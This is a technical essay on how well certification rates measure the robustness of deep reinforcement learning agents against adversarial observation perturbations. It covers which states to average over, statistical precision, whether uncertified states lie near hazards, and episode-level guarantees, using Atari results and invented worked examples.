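In theory, robustness is a condition on every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that an adversary can reduce the agent's return by at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities at any state. That maximum is impossible to compute for an Atari game, so in training they replace it with a penalty summed over sampled states. The penalty therefore widens margins at the states the agent visits, and the usual protocol later measures margins at much the same states.

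The sampled states are a little more varied than those of a clean episode. RADIAL's Q-networks learn from a replay buffer of 200,000 recent steps, and by the end of training the agent still takes a random action 5 per cent of the time (1 per cent in RoadRunner), which moves it slightly off its usual path. Nie and colleagues train their student on 100,000 states that the teacher visited, but they measure the rate on states that the student visits. If the student behaves differently from the teacher, some of these states will be unlike any in its training data.

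Training also changes which states the agent visits. The penalty alters the agent's value estimates, which changes its actions and therefore the states that follow. The agent doesn't seek out easily certified states, because the penalty isn't part of the reward. In Freeway, an ordinary DQN has a clean score of 33.9 and the SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation has 30.0, so the second agent must be playing differently, and its certification rate of 1.000 is an average over different states.

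The extreme case is a policy that ignores its observation and therefore has a rate of 1, as in the three-state environment, though it may still score points. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The aim is to cross as often as possible in a limited time, and the agent can only move up or down (*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, 2026). Cars that hit the chicken only push it back (*Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026), so an agent that always pressed "up" would get across now and then.

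Oikarinen and colleagues may have trained an agent of this kind. They tried two versions of RADIAL, the first of which minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under disturbance. Part of that bound is the squared distance between an action's estimate and the lowest or highest value the estimate could take within the budget. That part is zero for a network that doesn't respond to the picture.

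In Freeway, this first version scored 21.75, with a standard error of 0.28, both on clean observations and under PGD attacks with budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. Its certification rate at 1/255 was 1.000, compared with 0.998 for the second version, which scored 33.2 on clean observations.

The second version gave similar results when the researchers made its requirement stricter. The lowest possible estimate for the chosen action must exceed the highest possible estimate for each other action by at least c times the difference between their undisturbed estimates. Disturbance may therefore remove up to half of that difference at the default c = 0.5, but only a quarter at c = 0.75. At c = 0.75, the BankHeist agent scored 896 at every budget from 0 to 5/255, while the default agent scored 1,349.5 on clean observations. The RoadRunner agent scored 4,870 at every budget, while the default agent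 scored 44,495 on clean observations. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was too strict and the policy collapsed to something simple. They give no certification rates for these two agents.

The scores suggest that these three policies barely use their input. A policy could in principle watch the cars closely and have margins so wide that no attack up to 5/255 changes its actions, but it ought to score higher than 21.75 in a game where an ordinary DQN gets 33.9. Someone with the trained networks could settle the question by feeding them a black frame, or frames in shuffled order, and counting how many actions change. It would also help to know the share of steps on which an agent takes its most common action. If that share is 1, a certification rate of 1 is not evidence of robust perception.

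### After the first changed action

The clean distribution is the right one to average over until an adversary changes an action. Up to then, the agent acts as it would have without the attack and passes through the same states as in a clean episode. The uncertified states on the clean path are therefore where an attack might begin. After the first changed action, the agent may reach states that no clean episode visits, as the car did at the pillar. Oikarinen and colleagues raise the same objection to the rate.

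In that attacked episode, the car passed through eight states before the crash, with gaps of 3.1, 2.9, 2.7, 2.5, 2.3, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 metres. Only the first four are certified at a budget of 0.4 metres, so the certification rate is 0.5 for the attacked episode, compared with 0.6 for the clean one.

Averaging over attacked episodes has two drawbacks. First, the result depends on the attack, and a weak attack may not lead the agent to the states that a harmful one would. The PGD attack in these papers only tries to change the action, whether or not the new action is worse, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that it sometimes raised the score. Second, successful attacks tend to shorten episodes, so pooling gives those episodes less weight, as with the robot's fall.

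Oikarinen and colleagues' procedure for estimating return under attack could also give a certification rate over attacked states with almost no extra computation. At every step, a verifier lists the actions that the agent might be made to take, and the agent takes the worst of them. The state is certified if the list has only one action, so the rate is the fraction of steps where this happens. However, they report returns for this procedure, not certification rates.

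One could also start the agent in a random state. Atari games usually randomize the start only slightly. *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* (2021) follows the standard preprocessing, in which the game begins with a random number of up to 30 "do nothing" actions. This shifts the timing but leaves the agent on a normal path. A more thorough test would draw states from the whole range the environment allows. For the car, with gaps drawn evenly between 0 and 6 metres, a 0.8-metre stretch around each of the two thresholds is uncertified, so the rate is 1 − 1.6/6, or about 0.73. This measures the policy as a whole, but many of the states might never come up, even under attack.

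New levels are a more natural source of unfamiliar states. Oikarinen and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both trained agents on some levels of ProcGen, a set of games with program-generated levels, and tested them on others. In the game Jumper, Nie and colleagues' agent scored 9.10 on the training levels and 4.65 on the full range of levels. Since the agent played so much worse on unfamiliar levels, its margins may have been narrower there too. Both papers report scores for ProcGen but no certification rates.

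Noisy episodes are a compromise in which the agent acts on readings with random errors and drifts a little from its clean path, while the verifier tests the true states it passes through. Suppose the car's reading is off by 0.2 metres at each step, too high or too low with equal probability. The first six states are the same as before. At step 7 the gap is 2.9 or 1.9 metres, each with probability one half. At step 8 it is 2.7 metres with probability three quarters and 1.7 with probability one quarter. On every path, the gap is then 2.5 metres at step 9 and 2.3 at step 10. The expected number of certified states is 6.25 out of 10, a rate of 0.625.

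Random noise rarely produces the harmful sequence an adversary would choose. Here it raises the rate slightly because it sometimes makes the car steer away early.

| States tested | What the rate measures | Rate for the car at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean episodes | How often an attack could not begin | 0.6 |
| Attacked episodes | How exposed the agent is on the path of one particular attack | 0.5 |
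| States drawn at random | How much of the state space the policy handles stably | 0.73 |
| Noisy episodes | How exposed the agent is near its usual path | 0.625 |

Zhang, Oikarinen, Nie and their colleagues all report a single rate per agent and budget, with no figures from the other three rows to compare it with. Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to provide this comparison either. Some of it relies on noisy episodes, but for another purpose. The smoothing in *CAMP in the Odyssey* uses the rewards from many noisy runs to derive a lower bound on the expected return.

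*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends this to an exponential utility of the return, which can give bad episodes extra weight. These certificates cover the whole episode, so they don't require choosing which states to average over, but they also don't show at which points in the episode the agent is vulnerable.

### How precise the rate is

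Fifty episodes can easily contain 20,000 states. If the states were independent, a rate of 0.9 would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20,000), or about 0.002, and reporting it to three decimals would almost be justified.

The states in an episode aren't independent. Consecutive observations are four frames apart and look nearly the same, so the verifier tends to pass or fail them together. In the car's clean episode, the uncertified states at steps 5, 6 and 7 all belong to a single approach to one threshold. States further apart can also be related, since an agent that enters a difficult region may stay there for hundreds of steps.

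Suppose an agent plays 50 episodes of 400 steps. The certification rate is 0.95 in 45 of them and 0.45 in the other 5, where the agent ends up in a difficult part of the game. The overall rate is 0.9. The rates of single episodes have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the standard error of the overall rate is 0.15/√50, or 0.021. This is ten times what it would be if the 20,000 states were independent. The estimate is about as precise as one from 200 independent states.

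The remedy is to resample whole episodes, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. Record the length and the number of certified states for each of the n episodes.
2. Draw n episodes from this list at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the rate over the drawn episodes, pooled or averaged by episode, whichever the paper reports.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

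In the example, about 95 per cent of resamples contain between 1 and 9 difficult episodes, which gives an interval from 0.86 to 0.94. Resampling individual states would give roughly 0.896 to 0.904.

The same reasoning applies to the two RoadRunner figures, 0.475 and 0.602. Assuming they came from the same 50 and 20 episodes as the returns, chance alone could plausibly explain the gap only if the rates of single episodes had a standard deviation of about 0.24 or more, which would be large but possible. Readers could check this only if the papers published the rate for each episode.

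Even whole episodes may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN scored exactly 30 in each of its 50 Freeway episodes, which suggests that the episodes were very similar. If an agent always takes its best action and only the number of "do nothing" actions at the start is random, there are only about 30 different episodes, and 50 random draws would include about 25 of them. It is better to play each one once. The rate over those starts then has no sampling error, but how the agent would do from other starts remains unknown.

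Resampling also fails for a rate of 1.000, because every resample gives 1.000 again. An upper limit can instead be calculated directly. If 5.8 per cent of all episodes contained an uncertified state, the probability that 50 independent episodes all had none would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. So after 50 fully certified episodes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of episodes with an uncertified state is about 6 per cent. The limit is higher if the 50 episodes are near-copies of one another.

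These intervals all describe one trained network. A second training run with the same settings would produce a network with different margins and behavior. On robot-control tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents at least 15 times per method because the results varied so much, and they showed the spread of the returns. But their Atari table has one rate per method and game.

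## Whether uncertified states lie near hazards

Two agents with the same certification rate can differ greatly in how dangerous their uncertified states are. One driving agent may lack certificates only on an open road, where a steering error does no harm, and another only in the seconds before a possible crash. A second rate, computed over the dangerous states alone, can distinguish them, but this requires first deciding which states are dangerous.

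### Measuring the danger at a state

A hazard state is a state from which one or a few wrong actions lead to failure. Researchers can identify hazard states in any simulator that can save and restore its state. They restore a visited state, force the agent to take a sequence of at most k actions, and then let the clean policy finish the episode on correct readings. If any such sequence ends in failure, the state is a hazard at level k.

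In a game with a running score, failure is a matter of degree, and lost return is a better measure:

D(s) = Q(s, a\*) − minₐ Q(s, a).

D(s) is the return the agent can expect to lose by taking the worst action once in state s. A state is a hazard if D(s) exceeds a chosen threshold. D(s) can be large where the action gap is small, because the gap compares the best action only with the next best. If two of three actions are worth 10 points and the third is worth 0, the action gap is 0 and D(s) is 10.

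The Q-values in this formula should come from simulated play, not the network. The verifier already uses the network's estimates, so if those estimates wrongly made a situation look harmless, they would distort both measurements.

In the car's clean episode, the pillar beside step 9 juts 1.6 metres out from the wall. (The car and this section's other worked examples are again invented.) Steering towards the wall brings the car 1.2 metres closer to it, wind included. At step 8 the car is 2.7 metres from the wall, so one such mistake would leave it 1.5 metres away at step 9, and it would hit the pillar. At step 7 the gap is 1.9 metres, and the same mistake would leave 0.7 metres, too little for the car to get clear in the one remaining step. Steps 7 and 8 are therefore hazards at level 1, where one wrong action loses three points. A single wrong action at any other step loses none. At level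 2, steps 5 and 6 are also hazards, because steering towards the wall twice from 2.3 or 2.1 metres takes the car into it.

At a budget of 0.4 metres, step 8 has a certificate and steps 5, 6 and 7 do not. The certification rate within hazards is 0.5 at level 1 and 0.25 at level 2, while the rate over the remaining states is 0.63 at level 1 and 0.83 at level 2. Because these rates change with the level while the overall rate stays at 0.6, any rate inside or outside hazards should be reported with its level.

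This definition of a hazard ignores what an adversary can achieve. At step 7 the fatal action is to steer towards the wall, but the car does this only at readings above 4 metres, which an error of 0.4 metres can't produce. So at an uncertified hazard the adversary may be able to change the action, but it can't always force the fatal one. But because the label "hazard" depends on neither the budget nor the verifier, comparing it with certification isn't circular.

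### The certification rate within hazards

The hazard rate is the certification rate over hazard states only:

ACR_H(ε) = (certified hazard states) / (visited hazard states).

If hazards make up a share w of all visited states, and ACR_R is the rate over the rest, then

ACR = w · ACR_H + (1 − w) · ACR_R.

Suppose a verifier tests 10,000 states, of which 500 are hazards, and certifies 97 per cent of the 10,000. The certification rate is the same whether the 300 uncertified states lie near the hazards or far from them.

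| Uncertified states that are hazards | Rate within hazards | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 1.00 | 0.968 |
| 15 of 300 (spread evenly) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 250 of 300 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 300 of 300 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

If the states come from 500-step episodes, each episode contains 25 hazards on average. If the uncertified states are spread evenly, fewer than one of those 25 hazards lacks a certificate. If 250 of the 300 uncertified states are hazards, 12 or 13 of the 25 lack one.

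The last row is the worst case, and it follows from a general bound:

ACR_H ≥ 1 − (1 − ACR) / w.

The bound is useful only if hazards are more common than uncertified states. At an overall rate of 0.97, it is zero if hazards make up 3 per cent of the states or fewer. If hazards were at most 1.6 per cent of the agent's steps in BankHeist, Zhang and colleagues' rate of 0.984 would be compatible with none of them being certified. If w is unknown, only a rate of exactly 1 shows that every hazard among the visited states was certified.

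### The case for harmless uncertified states

There is good reason to expect uncertified states to be the harmless ones. A DQN's action is easier to certify when its value estimate is well ahead of the others. Suppose the verifier can prove that no disturbance within the budget changes the difference between any two estimates by more than Δ. It then certifies every state in which the chosen action leads by more than Δ. In an uncertified state, the adversary can only force actions whose estimates are at most Δ below the chosen action's.

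If Δ is 0.05 points, for example, a single changed action lowers the estimated return by at most 0.05 points, and 100 changed actions would lower it by at most 5 points in total.

Oikarinen and colleagues built this idea into the training of their RADIAL agents. The overlap is the amount by which another action's highest possible estimate exceeds the chosen action's lowest possible one, plus the default margin of half their undisturbed difference. The loss multiplies each overlap by that undisturbed difference:

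loss at s = Σ over other actions y of [Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)]₊ · overlap(s, y, ε),

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers by 0. Their reasoning is that an overlap between two nearly equal actions is acceptable, because the agent loses nothing by taking the other one.

In one state, the estimates are 2.00 and 1.98, and each can move by 0.05. The overlap is 2.03 − 1.95 + 0.01 = 0.09. The loss is the overlap weighted by the difference between the estimates, or 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0018. In a second state, the estimates are 2.00 and 1.00, and each can move by 0.6. The overlap is 1.60 − 1.40 + 0.50 = 0.70, and the loss is also 0.70 because the weight is 1.00. Reducing the overlap by a given amount lowers the loss 50 times as much in the second state as in the first. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss just by shrinking the difference between its estimates.

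RADIAL should therefore leave its uncertified states where the choice of action has little effect on the return. But the weight depends on the network's own estimate of that effect. If crashes are rare in the training data, the network may underestimate how much they reduce the return, and the weight will be too low in states where a crash is possible. For agents trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities directly, Oikarinen and colleagues weight the overlap by the difference in probability between two actions. That difference need not match the return the agent would lose by taking the less likely action.

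The argument applies less well to Nie and colleagues' SortRL network, because it only learns to copy choices and its training widens narrow margins regardless of how serious a mistake would be. A narrow margin in such a network is weak evidence that little is at stake.

The argument also assumes that Δ is about the same in every state, which can fail even for a network whose estimates are perfect. With the car back at step 8, the pillar is one step ahead and three points are still to be earned. Suppose that steering costs 0.01 points. At a gap of 1.7 metres, going straight ends in a crash and is worth 0, while steering away is worth 2.99, which is almost the largest action gap possible. At a gap of 1.9 metres, going straight clears the pillar and is worth 3, which is 0.01 more than steering away. A perfect Q-network therefore steers away at 1.7 metres and goes straight at 1.9, and an error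 of just over 0.1 metres in the reading is enough to cause a crash.

The chosen action has a huge lead at 1.7 metres, but it vanishes within 0.1 metres. Near a hazard, a small change in position can make the difference between full return and none, so the estimates have to change steeply there. The certificate depends on the lead divided by how fast it changes, and both the lead and its rate of change tend to grow as the car approaches the pillar.

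### The certified radius during a game of Pong

Pong offers the most direct evidence for the first argument. Wu and colleagues plotted the certified radius of their smoothed agents at every step, and the radius rose and fell in a regular cycle with all the training methods they compared. They set two successive rallies, from frame 320 to 400 and from frame 400 to 480, beside the pictures from the game. The agent won a point in each, and the two cycles were nearly alike:

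1. The ball starts out towards the opponent, and the radius stays low.
2. The opponent returns the ball, and the radius gradually increases while the agent moves into position.
3. The ball flies towards the agent, which hits it back. The radius increases rapidly.
4. The opponent misses, the ball leaves the screen, and the radius plunges.

Wu and colleagues explain the cycle by noting that every move matters when the ball is approaching, while no move is critical when it is flying away or absent. If so, a Pong agent's uncertified states at a moderate budget would mostly be ones where changing the action does no harm, and the certification rate near hazards would be higher than the overall rate.

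The paper doesn't test the explanation by forcing wrong actions and measuring the lost points, and it plots the radii as curves without giving a separate rate for the critical phase. The agent also won both rallies. Rallies that a Pong agent loses would be more informative, because a low radius while the ball approaches might be the first sign that the agent will lose the point.

Pong's action set allows an agent to be uncertified in a state when it is at no risk. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent chooses among six actions, four of which have no effect. When the paddle should stay where it is, those four actions are equally good, and switching between them changes nothing.

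Robust training can remove this pattern. Zhang and colleagues' fully certified Pong agent had certificates even when the ball was out of play, so its training must have created margins between equally good actions. For such an agent, the size of a margin is a poor indicator of how much the choice of action matters.

### Two ways round an obstacle

The opposite argument starts from the places where a policy switches actions. The uncertified band around each switch is at least 2ε wide, as it was around the car's two thresholds. The argument therefore depends on whether switches tend to lie near hazards.

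Uncertified states need not lie near hazards. A pole balanced on a cart falls over if it tilts too far. A sensible policy pushes the cart one way when the pole leans left and the other way when it leans right, so a small error in the reading can change the push when the pole is nearly upright. When the pole already leans heavily, which is the hazard, the policy pushes the same way for every reading close to the true one. Similarly, the car beside the wall has a certified radius of 1.5 metres at a gap of 0.5 metres, because it steers away at every reading below 2 metres.

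An obstacle in the middle of the road is different because a car can pass it on either side. A car on the left half should pass on the left and a car on the right half should pass on the right, so the policy has to switch from one to the other somewhere in front of the obstacle.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem. They consider a system whose state x changes as dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), where π is the policy and f describes the physics. They prove that the following six conditions cannot all hold:

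1. The policy is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state.
2. The physics f is Lipschitz continuous too.
3. From every starting state, the system stays in safe states up to a time T.
4. At time T it is in the goal region, whatever the starting state.
5. The goal region is contractible: any closed loop in it can shrink to a point without passing through unsafe states.
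6. The set of starting states is not contractible. It might, for example, contain a ring of positions around an obstacle.

The proof follows such a ring through time. Under conditions 1 and 2, the state at any later moment depends continuously on the starting state, so the ring remains a closed loop as its points move. It never touches the obstacle (condition 3) and ends up inside the goal region (condition 4), where it can shrink to a point (condition 5). Together, these two movements shrink the original ring to a point without crossing the obstacle, which contradicts condition 6.

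This theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary road, where the starting positions don't surround the obstacle. Under a second theorem, which does apply, no continuous policy can produce the best solution if that solution passes the obstacle on different sides depending on the start. A continuous policy may still be safe if it always passes on the same side, but some cars then take a detour.

Zou and colleagues tested the idea in two simulated driving tasks. In one, the car had to get round a stationary obstacle. In the other, it had to keep to its line while another vehicle approached from the left at constant speed, either speeding up to pass first or slowing down to give way. They compared two standard methods that learn continuous policies with their own, which can jump from one action to another. In the first task, they started the car at the centre and 0.01 metres to either side. The continuous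 policy made only small adjustments and violated the safety constraint, while the policy from their own method turned sharply to one side. A real warehouse robot driving at 0.3 metres per second gave the same result. With the continuous policy, it avoided a square obstacle when it started from the side but hit it when it started from the centre.

The theorem concerns policies with continuous actions, and Zou and colleagues don't discuss disturbed readings. A DQN chooses from a list of actions, so its output jumps at every boundary where its choice changes, and condition 1 never holds unless the agent always takes the same action. The geometry still carries over. A DQN that passes some obstacles on the left and others on the right has a boundary between the two choices, and no state within ε of that boundary can be certified.

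For continuous actions, the two kinds of safety conflict at the centre line. The continuous policy barely changes its steering angle when the reading shifts by a centimetre or two, so it would do well on a certificate that bounds the change in the action, but it collides even with correct readings. The policy whose steering angle jumps would fail the same test but drives safely.

### When a switch becomes dangerous

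A changed action at the switch between steering left and right often does no harm by itself, because the car can pass on either side. Suppose a block stands on the centre line, four steps ahead. At each step the car moves half a metre left or right, and after the fourth step it must be at least a metre from the centre line. The policy steers right when its position reading is on the right half of the road and left when it is on the left half. The car starts 0.1 metres to the right of the line.

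With correct readings, the car is 0.1, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.6 metres to the right at the start of the four steps. These distances are also its certified radii, so at a budget of 0.5 metres only the first state is uncertified. If the block is part of a 100-step episode in which every other state is certified, the certification rate is 0.99.

If an adversary can disturb the readings by up to 0.5 metres, it can make the car hit the block. It makes the car steer left at step 1, to 0.4 metres left of the line, then right at step 2, back to where it started, and left again at step 3. With one step left, the car can get no further than 0.9 metres from the line, so it hits the block.

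The car could still have cleared the block after each of the first two changed actions, so the uncertified starting state is a hazard only from level 3. Forcing one wrong action there would make the state look harmless. The deciding state, 0.1 metres from the line with two steps left, never occurs in the clean episode.

Wu and colleagues provide a finer certificate that partly addresses this problem. Besides the radius within which the action can't change, they compute a radius within which it stays among the k actions with the highest averages. The formula is the usual one with the (k + 1)-th best action in place of the runner-up. Suppose that with σ = 0.1 the rescaled averages are 0.7 for left, 0.7 for right and 0.3 for straight on. The ordinary radius is 0, but the radius for the best two is 0.052, so no disturbance shorter than that can make the car drive straight at the obstacle. The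 certificate can therefore distinguish harmless uncertainty about which side to take from a risk of choosing the fatal action. It doesn't prevent the crash above, which the adversary caused by alternating between left and right.

How often a policy comes close to such a switch depends on its usual path. Zou and colleagues found that the starts from which the continuous policy failed made up a tiny part of the state space, less than a centimetre across. They believe this is why earlier studies, which tested their methods from a limited number of random starts, found them all safe. The uncertified band around a switch is much wider than this failure region because it grows with the budget. If the car were equally likely to start anywhere on a 6-metre road, one episode in six would start within the 1-metre band around the centre line.

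Once the car commits to one side, it leaves the band, so most of a clean episode's uncertified states before an obstacle should occur early in the approach, when there is still time to correct a mistake. The switch close to the obstacle is more dangerous, but the clean policy hardly ever reaches it.

### Traffic and pedestrians

Driving is a natural place to test whether real agents follow the Pong pattern or the obstacle pattern. Wu and colleagues also tested nine training methods in Highway, a simulated road on which the agent can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The agent earns more reward for driving fast, keeping to the rightmost lane and avoiding crashes. Its observation is a five-row table of the positions and velocities of its own vehicle and the four nearest vehicles.

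The paper plots the certified radius against the step number, averaged over ten episodes of at most 30 steps. Because traffic differs between episodes, this average mixes steps close to another car with steps on an empty road. The paper compares the training methods but doesn't relate the radius to the distance from other vehicles. That distance could be read off the observation, so the analysis would need no new simulations.

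Everett and colleagues studied an agent that has to reach a goal without hitting a second agent that crosses its path. They used CARRL, a method that *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) had introduced the year before. CARRL changes how the agent chooses actions without changing the trained network. For each action, a verifier computes a lower bound on the network's value estimate over all true states compatible with the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

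The agent moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. The disturbance affected only the reading of the other agent's position. Collisions increased drastically as the disturbance grew without CARRL, but fell with CARRL as the assumed disturbance increased. The reward recovered as the assumed disturbance rose to roughly 0.1, then dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2.0, the agent ran away from the other one and never reached its goal.

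Everett and colleagues don't report a certification rate, but their results bear on the action-gap argument. The network's estimates for both actions they plotted were lower with the other agent at a close position than at a distant one. A hazard can therefore lower the value of every action without widening the best action's lead, which the verifier relies on. They also suspect that very cautious behaviour takes the agent into states far from its training data, where the estimates are unreliable.

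CARRL provides a certificate of another kind, which bounds the loss and not the change of action. If a is the action that CARRL takes, and Q_l and Q_u are the lower and upper bounds on the estimates, then the best action in the unknown true state is better than a by at most

max over all actions b of Q_u(b) − Q_l(a).

In the test at a single state, the two overlapping intervals are [1.6, 2.3] and [0.9, 1.7]. CARRL takes the first action, and its loss is at most 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. Comparing the first action only with the other one tightens this bound to 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, since an action can't be worse than itself.

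Such a bound would help sort uncertified states into those where the adversary can lower the agent's score by a tenth of a point and those where it can make the agent lose the whole episode. The bound depends on the network's estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume have converged to the true values, though they acknowledge that a trained network's estimates never quite converge.

### How few steps decide an episode

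The distribution of uncertified states matters most if a handful of steps decide the outcome. Several studies have tested this by disturbing only selected steps. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games and found that disturbing about a quarter of the steps reduced the reward as much as disturbing all of them. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, also needed fewer disturbances when they used the agent's value estimates to choose which steps to disturb.

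Later attacks needed far fewer steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attack could succeed by disturbing two steps in Pong and Breakout, and one step in the racing simulator TORCS.

A certification rate of 0.97 leaves 15 uncertified steps in a 500-step episode, many more than two. But these studies attacked agents without robust training, and the ordinary DQN that Zhang and colleagues tested in Pong had a certification rate of 0.0. An adversary can attack such an agent at almost any moment. Against an agent with a rate of 0.97, it can only start from an uncertified state, and the uncertified states may not include the decisive moments.

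Lin and colleagues' result also weakens the action-gap argument for ordinary agents. They chose the moments when the agent most strongly preferred one action to another, and the disturbances still worked. A strong preference didn't protect these agents, because a small change in the picture changed their outputs so much. The argument becomes plausible only after training has limited that sensitivity, as the RADIAL loss and Zhang and colleagues' penalty both aim to do.

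### The missing measurement

Zhang, Oikarinen, Nie and their colleagues report certification rates, and Wu and colleagues report radii step by step, but none of them plot certification against distance to a hazard. The closest evidence is the Pong cycle, which concerns only one game. That is too little to say whether a typical agent's uncertified states tend to lie near hazards or away from them.

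The measurement isn't difficult in a simulator, but it takes many runs. A state's distance to failure can be defined as the smallest level k at which it is a hazard, and the certification rate can be plotted against k. Level 1 alone, which is tested by forcing single wrong actions, requires 50,000 runs for 10,000 visited states in a game with six actions, because each of the five actions the agent didn't choose must be tried in each state. It requires more if the game is random.

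Sampling reduces the number of runs needed. In the example with 300 uncertified states, the researcher could test all 300 but only 1,000 of the 9,700 certified ones, which takes 6,500 runs. Suppose 250 of the uncertified states and 26 of the 1,000 sampled certified states are hazards. The 9,700 certified states would then contain about 252 hazards, so the estimated share of hazards that are certified would be 252/502, or 0.50. If the sampled states were independent, the standard error would be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.50 from the 0.97 expected if hazards were spread evenly across states.

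## What a certification rate proves about an episode under attack

Nobody can say how much an attack on an agent's uncertified states would hurt its performance without knowing where those states lie. If an episode has no uncertified states, the adversary has nothing to attack, so the per-state certificates together amount to a proof about the whole episode.

### An episode with no uncertified states

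Zhang and colleagues give the argument for one step: if a disturbance doesn't change a DQN agent's action, it doesn't change the reward or the next state either. Induction extends this to a whole episode. (Their paper doesn't spell out the induction. The other bounds and examples in this section also come from the definitions and not from a paper, except where the text names one.)

An agent runs a clean episode in an environment without randomness, and every state it visits, s₁ to s_T, is certified at budget ε. The agent then starts again from s₁, this time with an adversary.

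1. At step 1 the attacked agent is in s₁, because the adversary changes readings and not the environment.
2. Suppose the attacked agent is in sₜ at step t. The adversary reports some reading in B(sₜ). Because sₜ is certified, the agent takes its clean action on every reading in B(sₜ), including this one.
3. The same action in the same state gives the same reward and leads to the same next state, sₜ₊₁.

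Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends. The attacked agent therefore passes through the same states as the clean one and gets the same return.

The proof holds however the adversary picks its readings, even if it remembers the episode so far, chooses at random or changes its method halfway. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, assume an adversary that looks only at the current state. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* uses an adversary with one budget for the whole sequence of disturbances. The proof covers that adversary too, because no single disturbance can be larger than the whole sequence.

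The proof requires that the agent's action depend only on the current observation. An Atari agent that reads the last four frames together meets this condition if the verifier treats the four frames as one observation. The proof doesn't cover an agent with its own memory, because small disturbances can build up in that memory from step to step, while the verifier tests each state with the memory from a clean episode.

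Smoothed agents need more care, because every certificate in the episode has to be right. Wu and colleagues certify single actions and whole returns by separate methods. Combining their action certificates over 1,000 steps requires bounds on 2,000 sampled averages, and limiting the chance of any error to 1 per cent requires a permitted error α of 0.000005 for each bound. This shrinks the radius in the earlier example from 0.0102 to 0.0068.

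The proof covers only budgets below the smallest of the certified radii r₁ to r_T along a clean episode. The car beside the wall has an average radius of 0.5 metres, but its proof holds only for budgets below 0.1 metres, its smallest radius, which occurs at steps 6 and 7.

The converse of the guarantee is false, so an episode with uncertified states may still be safe. At a budget of 0.2 metres, the car's steps 6 and 7 are uncertified, and the adversary can change the action at both. But the car hits the pillar only if it goes straight when the gap is 1.7 metres, which takes a reading error of 0.3 metres. No attack within the 0.2-metre budget lowers its return.

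### When the environment is random

Most environments involve chance. The next state then depends on the current state, the action and a random draw ξₜ:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ).

For the car, ξₜ could be the strength of the gust at step t. Suppose we draw all the gusts before the episode. Nothing random then remains, and the induction works as before. If a clean car meets these gusts and passes only through certified states, an attacked car that meets the same gusts passes through the same states, even if the adversary knows all the gusts in advance.

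The list can also include the agent's random choices, such as taking a random action 5 per cent of the time, provided they don't depend on the reading.

The proof covers only that list. Another set of gusts might carry the car into an untested state. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that their fully certified Pong agent's return can't change "given the specific initial conditions for testing". They consider it impractical to check every possible start, and point out that certificates for image classifiers likewise cover only a particular test set.

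In some Atari set-ups, the possible starts may be few enough to list. If episodes differ only in which of the 30 or so "do nothing" openings they use, one fully certified episode per opening would prove the agent's return for all of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The paper's Freeway agent also has a rate of 1.000, but the paper uses only Pong as its example when it claims that returns are unchanged. A rate rounded to three decimals doesn't establish that every state was certified. If 50 Freeway episodes had 2,000 decisions each, up to 49 of the 100,000 states could be uncertified and the rate would still round to 1.000. If those 49 states were in different episodes, the proof would fail for 49 of the 50 episodes.

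### From clean episodes to failure under attack

Call a clean episode exposed if it contains at least one uncertified state. For any list of random draws, the attacked episode can differ from the clean one only if the clean one is exposed. So if the attacked episode fails, either the clean episode with the same list fails too, or it is exposed. Averaging over lists gives

P(failure under attack) ≤ P(clean failure) + P(clean episode is exposed).

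If 1 per cent of clean episodes fail and 3 per cent are exposed, no adversary within the budget can make more than 4 per cent fail. If some episodes both fail and are exposed, the sum counts them twice, so the share of episodes that fail or are exposed is a slightly tighter limit.

The bound is useful because it holds for every adversary and both terms on the right come from clean episodes and a verifier, without any attack. A test with a particular attack can only measure how often that attack succeeds.

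The same reasoning limits how much an attack can lower the return. An attack can't change the return of an episode that isn't exposed, and it can lower the return of an exposed one by at most the full range of possible returns. Pong returns span 42 points, so if 2 per cent of an agent's clean episodes were exposed, an attack could lower its average return by at most 0.84 points.

### What the rate alone can guarantee

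Papers report the certification rate, not the share of exposed episodes. To get from one to the other, let every episode have T steps and let p be the certification rate. The average number of uncertified states per episode is T(1 − p). Each exposed episode contains at least one of them, so

P(clean episode is exposed) ≤ T(1 − p).

This is an instance of the union bound, which caps the chance that at least one of several events happens at the sum of their separate chances. Since an exposed episode contains at most T uncertified states, the share of exposed episodes is also at least 1 − p. The rate therefore determines the share only to within a factor of T.

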